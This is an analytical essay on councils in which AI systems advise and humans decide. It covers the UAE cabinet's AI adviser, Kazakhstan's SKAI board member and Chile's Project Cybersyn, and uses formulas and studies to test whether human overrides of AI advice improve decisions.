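# Councils in which AI analyses and people decide: how to design them, and what to do about slow politics

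## What these councils are and why they are proposed

An AI-advised council is a standing public body in which AI systems supply analysis, forecasts and recommendations while human members keep the right to decide. Officials already write briefs for ministers, engineers advise city councils, and economists present forecasts to central bank committees before the committees vote. In an AI-advised council, software does much of the reading and some of the recommending. The United Arab Emirates unveiled an AI adviser for its cabinet in September 2026 (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026), and the Abu Dhabi Executive Council met with an AI platform for the first time that month (The National, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*, 2026).

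### Who advises and who decides

From here on, "council" means the human members acting as a body, such as a city planning board that reads software forecasts of traffic before it votes on a road. The "adviser system" is the AI system or systems that produce the analysis, forecasts or recommendations, such as a model that estimates the chance of drought from snowpack and rainfall readings. The "secretariat" is the staff who run the adviser system, set the council's agenda and write its briefs. Members of a busy council may see the system's output only in the secretariat's briefs.

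A decision right is the recognised power to settle a matter, as distinct from the power to advise on it. An engineer can warn that a bridge is unsafe, but if the city's charter gives the council the power to close bridges, the bridge stays open until the council votes to close it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) bases its architecture on this distinction. The AI component supplies information and candidate actions, and a separate policy sets how much authority its output receives, based partly on how reliable it has been. The councils discussed here are more rigid, because the AI can only advise, however good its forecasts become.

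Holding a decision right is one thing and exercising it is another. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority", and showed how the two come apart. In their model a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and that is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her aims. Leaving out what it costs her to study, her expected gain is

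E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The same reasoning applies when a council takes the boss's place, as an example with invented figures shows. The council's members master one file in five (E = 0.2), and the adviser system always has an answer (e = 1). The council has the right to make every decision, but its own judgement settles only a fifth of the files. It gets 92% of the best possible result if the recommendations serve its aims well (α = 0.9), and 60% if they serve them badly (α = 0.5). α can fall short of 1 for a council too, because although a machine has no career to advance, the people who chose its data, targets and supplier have aims of their own.

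Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without judging it. In the model, this is the best an uninformed boss can do, because she would risk picking something worse on her own. She can still override the adviser system on any file, that is, make a decision that departs from its recommendation, but she has no good grounds for doing so.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most official guidance uses three phrases to describe the human role in such arrangements, all defined in the Australian government's glossary *Key terms*. A human is in the loop when nothing takes effect until a person approves it. For example, a benefits officer signs each refusal before the letter goes out. A human is on the loop when the machine acts unless a person watching it steps in. For example, software runs a city's traffic lights while a controller watches and can take over a junction. Humans are out of the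 loop when the machine acts on its own, as when a company lets software reject job applicants and nobody looks at the rejections.

That hiring example comes from *Humans in the Loop*, by three law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The paper draws the lines differently. It counts anyone who can change or approve an individual decision as in the loop, so the traffic controller could count too. Even someone who rubber-stamps every output counts, because the laws the paper examines routinely put people in that position. So when a government announces that its system has a human in the loop, that person may or may not be exercising any judgment.

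A finer scale helps with borderline cases. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, uses a five-level scale from Simmler and Frischknecht. At the first level, the machine offers options, such as a park, a commercial centre or apartments for a vacant site, and people choose. At the second, it acts once somebody approves. At the third, it acts unless somebody vetoes. At the fourth, it acts and informs people afterwards, and at the fifth, it acts without informing anyone. Councils in the full sense occupy the first two levels. The third is harder to classify. In Van Rooy's example, environmental rules update themselves on new data unless a policymaker objects, so policymakers keep the right to decide, but a change takes effect if they do nothing.

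### The argument for dividing the work

Supporters tend to present these arrangements as a way of combining human and machine strengths. Written out as an argument, the case rests on three stated premises:

1. *Reading.* An adviser system can read and combine far more data than council members can.
2. *Values.* Public decisions involve choices between values, and data alone do not settle those.
3. *Accountability.* Someone whom the public can remove must answer for the decision.

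Therefore the system should analyse and the members should decide.

Few people would now dispute the reading premise. *Hybrid Intelligence for Holistic UN Governance*, a proposal for joining human and artificial intelligence at the United Nations, starts from problems so entangled that they strain traditional governance, and names early warning from many sources, humanitarian logistics and climate modelling as places where AI could help. Members can rely on reading they could not do themselves without abdicating their role. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Christiano (2019) points out that people constantly act on the judgement of doctors and mechanics without being able to give the reasons behind it, and would be badly off if they didn't. But Christiano also takes from the economist Anthony Downs the thesis that this division of labour is the key obstacle to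 political equality. For a council, that suggests a worry about the secretariat, whose unelected staff work most closely with the adviser system and know things that the members do not.

The values premise is similar to the one behind futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that elected officials should define a measure of national wellbeing and prediction markets should then determine which policies would raise it most. In an AI-advised council, software plays roughly the role of the markets, but the design is more cautious because the members choose the policy as well as the goal. Tyler Cowen, another economist, objected that values and beliefs are not so easy to separate. His objection largely applies to councils too, and the invented case below shows where it becomes a problem.

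The case for accountability has some formal support, with a condition. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) models a government office with 20 elected officials and staff and four AI systems, which draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse the impact of regulations and handle constituents' letters. The officials review every output before acting, and the systems receive no feedback from them within the same decision cycle. The paper's impossibility theorem does not apply to this arrangement, and an observer can divide responsibility for the outcome fully among the participants, however autonomous the systems are. If there are feedback loops, in which an AI system observes human responses and adapts to them, this is possible only while the combined autonomy of the participants remains below a threshold. A council would seem to have such a loop if its members question the adviser system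 in session and get revised advice back, as one would want them to do.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, which supporters usually leave unstated, that a machine's analysis followed by a human decision keeps the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call reliance on this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Their example is a self-driving car that hands control to the driver when debris appears, because software is good at following a road and poor at improvising around debris. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's software switched itself off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver no time to act.

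They advise stating what the human is there to do, and list nine candidate roles, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, being accountable for it and adding friction. According to the argument above, council members' job is to choose between values and answer for the choice. Catching the adviser system's mistakes is a further job, which takes different skills and much more time.

### An invented river basin

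A made-up case makes the division of labour concrete. Suppose a river-basin council has nine members who decide on water restrictions, and a drought may be coming. Early restrictions cost 10 million, whether or not a shortage follows. If a shortage does come, having restricted early avoids 50 million of losses. Write p for the forecast chance of a shortage. Acting early then gains, on average and in millions,

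50p − 10

which is positive whenever p exceeds 10/50, or 0.2. The invented council's adviser system now puts the chance at 0.4. Early restrictions would therefore avoid an expected 20 million of losses at a cost of 10 million, and acting at once has an expected net gain of 10 million. There is some slack in this as well. The true chance could be little more than half of what the system forecasts and restrictions would still pay.

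This sum treats a million lost by one group as equal to a million lost by another. Suppose the 10 million falls mainly on small farms, and one member thinks their losses should count double. For that member the cost is 20 million, the threshold rises to 20/50 = 0.4, and the same forecast makes early restrictions a toss-up. The member reaches this result by changing the values premise, without disputing any gauge reading, and such differences in values are a decent reason to have nine people decide.

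The same sum illustrates Cowen's objection. Before the members met, someone in the secretariat, or a default setting in the software, had determined whether the 50 million included the loss of a wetland that dries out, and at what price. The members saw the result of that choice as if it were a fact about the river.

### The slowest part keeps the last word

The adviser system in the invented basin can revise its figure of 0.4 whenever a new gauge reading arrives. The council has to find a date, circulate papers, hear the farmers, bargain and vote. It is the slowest part of the arrangement, and by design nothing can bypass it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that hybrid systems can produce the worst of both worlds, in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

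Political statements about human control tend not to specify when or how quickly people must exercise it. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first of the four guardrails he proposed is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. In the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), he asks for "control at every level". Burnham was talking about frontier AI and the prospect of systems that build their successors, so it would be unfair to read his remarks as a policy for water boards. Still, a vote on every change in the forecast would satisfy his principle, and arguably so would a yearly review, so anyone setting up a council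 has to decide at which point in the process people exercise control, and at what speed.

In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) argues that designers of decision-making systems must consider when and how fast judgements should be made, and that those who ignore this misjudge the drawbacks and benefits of automation. Some delay is worthwhile, since hearing the farmers takes time and is part of what makes a restriction legitimate. Simply hurrying the members can also shift real authority to their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole list urgency as one cause of this shift, along with overload and having several superiors who share control. A nine-member council with a long agenda and a drought on the way has all three.

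Four problems recur in such councils, and each weakens a different part of the argument for them. Delay is the time lost between a problem and the effect of the response. It weakens the reading premise, because even an excellent forecast is of little use to a council that votes after the reservoir has dropped. Capture is the lasting or repeated steering of a public body towards a private or partisan interest. It weakens accountability, because the members now answer to somebody other than the public. Short-termism means giving later consequences less weight than the members' own stated aims would justify. It weakens the values premise, because the choice no longer reflects the values they profess. The threat of removal, which accountability depends on, may be what causes short-termism. Rubber-stamping defeats the unstated fourth premise, that the combination keeps the strengths of both, because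 nine people are then answerable for a restriction that none of them weighed.

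## What powers governments have given AI advisers so far

The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates has an official AI adviser. In Kazakhstan, an AI system called SKAI has a vote on the board of the sovereign wealth fund, the holding company for the state's largest businesses. Chile's Project Cybersyn was a precursor to both. Through it, Salvador Allende's government tried in the early 1970s to manage nationalised factories with the help of a mainframe computer.

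Government announcements of AI advisers tend to focus on what the systems can do. To judge a system, readers also need to know who has the authority to decide, how much of the advice outsiders can see, and what results anyone has measured.

| Arrangement | What the machine may do | Who holds the decision right | Advice made public | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor, 2026 | Analyse cabinet business, recommend, follow up on decisions | The cabinet, with some doubt about a separate system for issuing decisions | None | No measured result |
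| SKAI, Kazakhstan, 2025 | Analyse, recommend, cast one vote | The board, SKAI included, by simple majority | Some procurement figures, no votes | No measured result |
| Project Cybersyn, Chile, 1971 to 1973 | Filter factory data, raise alarms | Managers and officials | Some, through later histories | Fragments |

### The Emirati cabinet's 32 advisers

The United Arab Emirates introduced its AI adviser in steps over about seventeen months. In April 2025 the cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in legal research and in drafting laws, according to the news site Middle East AI News. The software links federal and local laws, court rulings, official procedures and public services in a single map. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet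 from January 2026, a title that suggests it can advise but not vote. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also sit on the Ministerial Development Council and on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

In April 2026 the government expanded its plans, giving itself two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, software that carries out chains of tasks on its own. It will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. That gives ministers a reason to use and praise the cabinet's adviser, and less reason to override it in front of colleagues.

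The Cabinet AI Advisor followed on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend a course of action. It also follows up with ministries on whether they have carried out decisions. Dubai Media Office says in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* that the recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", but does not name who approves them. Whoever approves them has a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole would call real authority.

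The same advisers serve the former Ministerial Development Council, now the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. That council reviews draft policies and laws and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The same software may therefore analyse a draft law twice, first for the council and then for the cabinet, which decides. If both groups of ministers rely on one analysis, the second approval is a weaker check than it appears.

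So far the ministers still appear to make the decisions. But at the September meeting the cabinet also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office says the system is meant "to ensure work continuity and a swift decision-making" and places it "within a governed framework", but does not set out the framework's rules.

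"Issuing" could mean that ministers agree on something and the software then drafts the text, collects signatures and publishes it. It could also mean that decisions come out between cabinet meetings, prepared by the software and approved by a few people, or by nobody in particular. Sheikh Mohammed's remark that the government's "decisions are continuous" fits either reading. An outsider would want to know whether people approve each decision or only supervise the software, because in the second case the cabinet has given it some power to decide as well as advise.

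### The claim that law-making became 70% faster

A Middle East AI News article gives three versions of the claim that AI speeds up law-making in the Emirati programme by up to 70%. In the first, trials in early 2025 sped up legislative drafting by that much. In the second, the project was "designed to" speed up the research, drafting and enactment of laws. In the third, the new office "successfully accelerated" legislative processes. The second version describes a target and the other two describe results, but the article provides no measurements for any of them. It doesn't list the laws, give start and end dates, or compare the results with an earlier period. It cites the prime minister's account on X as its source, and a note at the end discloses that AI helped with the writing and editing.

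The 70% figure is also ambiguous. If law-making takes 70% less time, a law that used to take 100 days now takes 30. If it runs at 1.7 times the old speed, the same law takes 59. "Up to" means that either reading describes only the best case, which could be a single short amendment. If the time saved is only in drafting, the whole process of making a law would shorten by less than the figure suggests.

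The Dubai Media Office reports many figures from the September meeting, including 308 million digital transactions and 92% customer satisfaction with priority services, but none for the speed of law-making. The claim about that speed is most likely a target that was later misreported as an achievement, though it could be true of some stage of some laws. It is a poor basis for anyone else's planning until the government publishes dates for laws drafted with and without the system.

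### A vote on Kazakhstan's state fund

Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh state fund, controls many of the country's largest companies in oil and gas, uranium, railways, electricity and telecommunications. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has put its value at $96 billion, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026). The government is the sole shareholder and elects the directors, and the prime minister chairs the board. On 25 September 2025 the government removed a director, leaving six people on the board, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (KASE, 2025). The next day the government elected SKAI to the board.

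In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund Samruk-Kazyna introduced SKAI as an independent director with voting rights, which makes it more than an adviser because it shares the power to decide. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, inside a closed system, and the fund has loaded it with board decisions going back to 2008.

Kazakh company law appears to rule this out. Under Article 54 of the Law on Joint Stock Companies, in the English translation on the legal database Adilet, only an individual may be a director, and directors may not transfer their functions to anyone else. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a commentary from the law firm Unicase, found nothing in the special law on the fund that overrides that rule. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to a provision that its sole shareholder elects the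 chair and members of the board. Ospanov replies that this provision covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. If it also removed the requirement that directors be individuals, the government, as sole shareholder, could presumably elect a company to the board.

Judging by the text, Ospanov seems to have the stronger argument. The commentary does not call the appointment unlawful, but it warns that a shareholder or a dissenting director might go to court over a decision in which SKAI took part, such as the terms of a bond issue. It recommends that investors get written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down such a decision.

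### How much SKAI's vote counts

Each director has one vote, and a simple majority of those attending carries a decision. When seven people and SKAI vote, a proposal needs five votes, so SKAI can change the outcome only if the people split four to three. The four win five to three if SKAI joins them, but the vote is tied if it joins the three. The chair can break a tie if the fund's charter allows it, which the law permits. The board had six people besides SKAI from late September until 20 December 2025, when the government elected another director. During that period, SKAI alone would have decided any vote on which the people split three to three.

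The board seldom meets face to face. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, lists 21 meetings on 79 matters in 2025, and the directors voted by absentee ballot at 16 of them. Ospanov asks who signs SKAI's ballot and whether that ballot counts towards the quorum. If an employee signs it, that looks rather like handing a director's functions to another person, which Article 54 forbids. The quorum seems the smaller worry, since it can be as low as half the board and the six directors who served all year missed two meetings between them.

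SKAI was on the board for seven of the 21 meetings and took part in six. The annual report explains directors' absences only as "for objective reasons". SKAI's attendance presumably depends on whether staff run it. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko made a broader point about this dependence when he told Fergana News that people will write the system's prompts and the public will never learn what they wrote.

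The fund's documents are also inconsistent about what SKAI is. The attendance list in the annual report includes it, but the directors' profiles cover only the seven people. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from the sustainability report, lists SKAI as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors, although the fund had announced it as independent. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), from the stock exchange KASE, gives the board "eight people", a total that includes SKAI.

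### What the fund has published

The annual report does not break down votes by director, and the fund does not appear to have published any of SKAI's votes elsewhere. The fullest account of SKAI at work covers its first meeting, on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier, and estimated that the fund would far exceed its plan for the year.

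The 75% is right, since the earlier figure was 411 billion. The contract numbers beside it are harder to believe. They show 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before, which would mean that year had fewer contracts than producers. Somebody probably mistyped a number, and the same figures appear in the government's version, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*. Outsiders cannot tell whether SKAI or a press officer made the mistake. Either way, a finance department does this sort of reporting. According to both accounts, SKAI can produce recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but neither account describes a specific recommendation or decision.

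There is also no published evidence that SKAI improved the fund. The fund had promised that SKAI would reduce "the influence of the human factor" and make its governance more transparent. But the board evaluation in the sustainability report is a questionnaire in which directors and staff assessed 2024, before SKAI joined. In November 2026 investigators detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and on 1 December Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", as Smolina reports. He also criticised ineffective boards and noted that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchases were deals between its own companies, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. By themselves, these problems are only weak evidence against SKAI, because some of the complaints go back to earlier managements and a board can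 only stop what is brought to it.

The fund is expanding its use of AI anyway. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* says that AI should support up to 70% of decisions in two years, as the fund extends its AI assistants to the companies it owns. This figure is unrelated to the Emirati 70%. It measures use, so a decision would presumably count even if the manager consulted the assistant and ignored its answer.

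### Company boards

Companies began using AI advisers before governments did. Fergana News traces the practice to Deep Knowledge Ventures in Hong Kong, which in 2014 gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments. Most later boards have been more cautious. In 2024, International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed an AI observer, Aiden Insight, which follows the discussion live and offers data and suggestions but has no vote. The American robotics firm Realbotix made a humanoid robot an adviser to its board.

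Observer status avoids most of the trouble that Ospanov describes, because nobody has to sign a ballot for an observer or count it towards a quorum. An observer that can give its analysis to every director before a vote also has most of the influence of a voting member, since an eighth of the votes matters only when the board is almost evenly split. For a public council, the vote seems to be the least useful part of the Kazakh design.

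### Project Cybersyn and its timed alarms

In the Chilean project, the computer had no vote and made hardly any recommendations. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run the growing number of state-owned companies. The historian Eden Medina (2011) describes the project in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The plan consisted of a telex network between factories and Santiago, software to filter the factories' data, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room.

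The software was designed to show managers only the exceptions. Factories sent in a few figures, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absenteeism, and the software turned them into ratios of actual performance to what the plant could achieve. A plant able to make 100 tonnes a day that made 80 would score 0.8. The software then used a Bayesian forecasting method to compare each new value with recent ones and estimate whether a change was noise, a one-off jump, a lasting shift or the start of a trend. A dip to 0.78 would normally raise no alarm, but several days at 0.6 would.

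In Beer's design, an alarm went first to the people running the plant, who had a set time to deal with it. If the ratio had not recovered by then, the alarm passed to the next level up, and so on towards the top of the state corporation. Beer meant this to protect local managers from interference from above while they were coping. Critics saw it as a tool of central control. Both could be right, depending on who sets the time limits. The system determined only who had to look at a problem and by when, and people still had to work out what to do.

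Much of this was never put into practice. The telex network worked, and when truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to direct the trucks still on the road. The filtering software ran on real data from some of the factories. The operations room reached the prototype stage, but the government never ran the economy from it. It had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, and wall screens for which staff prepared slides by hand. The simulator did not become a working guide to policy, and the full chain of timed alarms seems to have remained largely a design. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

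*The Planning Machine* (Morozov, 2014) describes a manager who saw a coal shortage coming and went to the mine to resolve it. Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage arrived days later. A timed alarm depends on the data that start its timer, and factories had little reason to send their figures quickly if the warnings came back late.

### What the missing records would have to contain

Outsiders can't tell whether any of these arrangements improves decisions without knowing what the system recommended on each item, what the members decided, why any decision differed from the advice, and what happened as a result. Neither the Emirati cabinet nor the Kazakh fund appears to have published this information for any decision.

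Judging how well a council checks its AI adviser would require knowing which recommendations it overrode and which turned out to be wrong, not just how many it overrode. Suppose the invented river-basin council has followed its adviser system on all of its last 20 decisions. Its members may have checked every recommendation and agreed, or they may have read none of them. Suppose a later review then finds that four of the 20 recommendations were wrong. The members accepted all four, so they were useless as a check on the system, however carefully they read. If they had overridden three of the four and accepted the other 16, they would have been a very useful check.

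Part of such a record should already exist in Kazakhstan. By law, the minutes of an in-person board meeting must show how each director voted on each question, and the company must keep those minutes and its absentee decisions. If SKAI has voted, the fund should be able to look up how it voted.

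## Testing whether a human final decision improves the result

With a full record of this kind, a council can work out whether its members improve on the adviser system. It needs to know how often the system is right, how often members overturn it when it is right, and how often they overturn it when it is wrong. Researchers have measured similar things for judges, radiologists and thousands of volunteers. They usually find that people with a machine's advice do better than people without it, but often worse than the machine alone.

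### The override formula

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to restrict water use, and suppose that one answer is right. The adviser system recommends that answer with probability a. Members overturn right advice at rate f and wrong advice at rate d. The final decision is right if the members keep good advice or overturn bad advice:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

If the members accepted everything, accuracy would be a. They help only if the mistakes they catch, (1 − a)d, outnumber the mistakes they introduce, af. Rearranging gives

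d/f > a/(1 − a)

The left side measures how well members tell bad advice from good. The right side is the odds that the advice is right.

Suppose the adviser system in the invented river basin is right 90% of the time, and members overturn 5% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, so the members lower accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, even though they are six times as likely to overturn wrong advice as right advice. Over 200 decisions, they would correct 6 of the system's 20 mistakes but overturn 9 of its 180 right recommendations. Because the system is right nine times as often as it is wrong, members would improve accuracy only if they were more than nine times as likely to overturn wrong advice as right advice.

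The required ratio rises steeply as the system improves. It is 2.3 for a system that is right 70% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. A council that improves accuracy with one version of the software can therefore reduce it after an upgrade, even if its members judge exactly as well as before.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

In the invented basin, a needless restriction costs 10 million, while failing to restrict before a shortage costs a net 40 million (50 million of losses less the 10 million saved). Write G for the average amount a good override saves and L for the average amount a bad one loses. Members now help if

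d/f > [a/(1 − a)] × (L/G)

Suppose members override only in the cautious direction, imposing restrictions when the system advises waiting. Their 6 good overrides save 40 million each and their 9 bad ones cost 10 million each, so the basin is 150 million better off, even though they made more mistakes than they corrected. The ratio they need drops from 9 to 2.25. If they override only to spare farmers a restriction, the 6 good overrides save 10 million each and the 9 bad ones cost 40 million each, so the basin is 300 million worse off. Accuracy is 88.5% in both cases.

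The cautious members do better only because the system was not cautious enough. If the secretariat had set it to count a missed shortage as four times as bad as a needless restriction, it would recommend restrictions more readily, and members who then added their own caution would probably restrict too often.

### A baseline from older systems

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 measured effects. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

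The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better, but it is the relevant one for judging whether a human final decision raises accuracy.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the machine was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Two of the experiments illustrate this, using the same interface and a machine with the same 73% accuracy. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the machine, which was worse than the machine alone. People classifying photographs of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the machine. By the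 formula, both groups needed a ratio of about 2.7, and only the group classifying birds reached it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges resemble council members more than online volunteers do, because they hold public office and their decisions bind other people. In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the judge decides on bail.

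Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm. A detained defendant has no chance to skip court, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges gives an idea of what those detained by stricter judges would have done. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not score worse merely for being lenient.

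Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to pick their overrides by coin toss. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to matters the algorithm did not cover, such as mental health and money troubles, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes the evidence on what the better judges do differently as suggestive, because the sample has only 62 judges. Still, a council shouldn't assume that its longest-serving members are the ones whose overrides help.

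A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from 1,891 cases, in which the judge was randomly shown or not shown the software's recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24% when the judge had. Seeing it did not detectably change the judge's error rate. The software alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, was also too harsh.

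The two studies probably disagree partly because they score harshness differently. In Dane County, every unnecessary demand for cash counted as an error, so a tool with a strict cut-off scored badly even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only the rankings. The Dane County result also depends on how errors are weighted. For missed court dates, the judge did clearly better than the software if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For new violent crime, the judge was already ahead at 0.35. The software was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

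Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An elected council may show the same pattern. If it does, a rise in agreement with the adviser system before an election would be weak evidence that members had learned to use it.

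### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) explains how good advice can fail to help experts who do pay attention to it. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five specialists supplied the correct answers for comparison. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

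Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. Access to the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy. An ideal combination of the radiologist's reading and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone, so the radiologists had useful information but used it badly.

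According to the researchers, radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow that worries the radiologist also raises the AI's estimate, which the radiologist then takes as independent confirmation. The researchers conclude that for most patients it would be better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone than to let the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

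*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of double counting, in which the value of advice depends on overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even people who double count. With moderate overlap, advice helps if the machine is strong and does harm if it is weak. With a lot of overlap, it is always better for either the person or the machine to decide alone. At every level of overlap, if the machine keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, letting the machine decide alone eventually gives the best results.

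For the invented basin council, this makes the farmers' hearing more valuable than rechecking the gauges. A member who has read the snowpack figures learns less than it seems from hearing that the adviser system also predicts a drought, because the system used the same figures. Members can add to the system's analysis if they know, for example, that half the valley has already switched to crops that need less water.

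### Trials with newer models

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was older than today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which writes text or produces images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the effects come with a test of the AI alone. The results also vary a great deal between experiments. Still, the overall pattern is the same as in the 2024 meta-analysis, although nearly all the studies are new and the kind of AI is different.

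Medical trials mostly fit this pattern. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Access to a language model barely changed their scores, while the model alone scored far higher. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and a customised GPT system first judged each case separately, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. This helped much more, but the doctors still did not outperform the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone.

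The clearest exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People working with GPT-4o scored higher than either they or GPT-4o did alone. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 39% alone, raised people's scores by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve.

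| Task | People alone | AI alone | People deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | about 80% |

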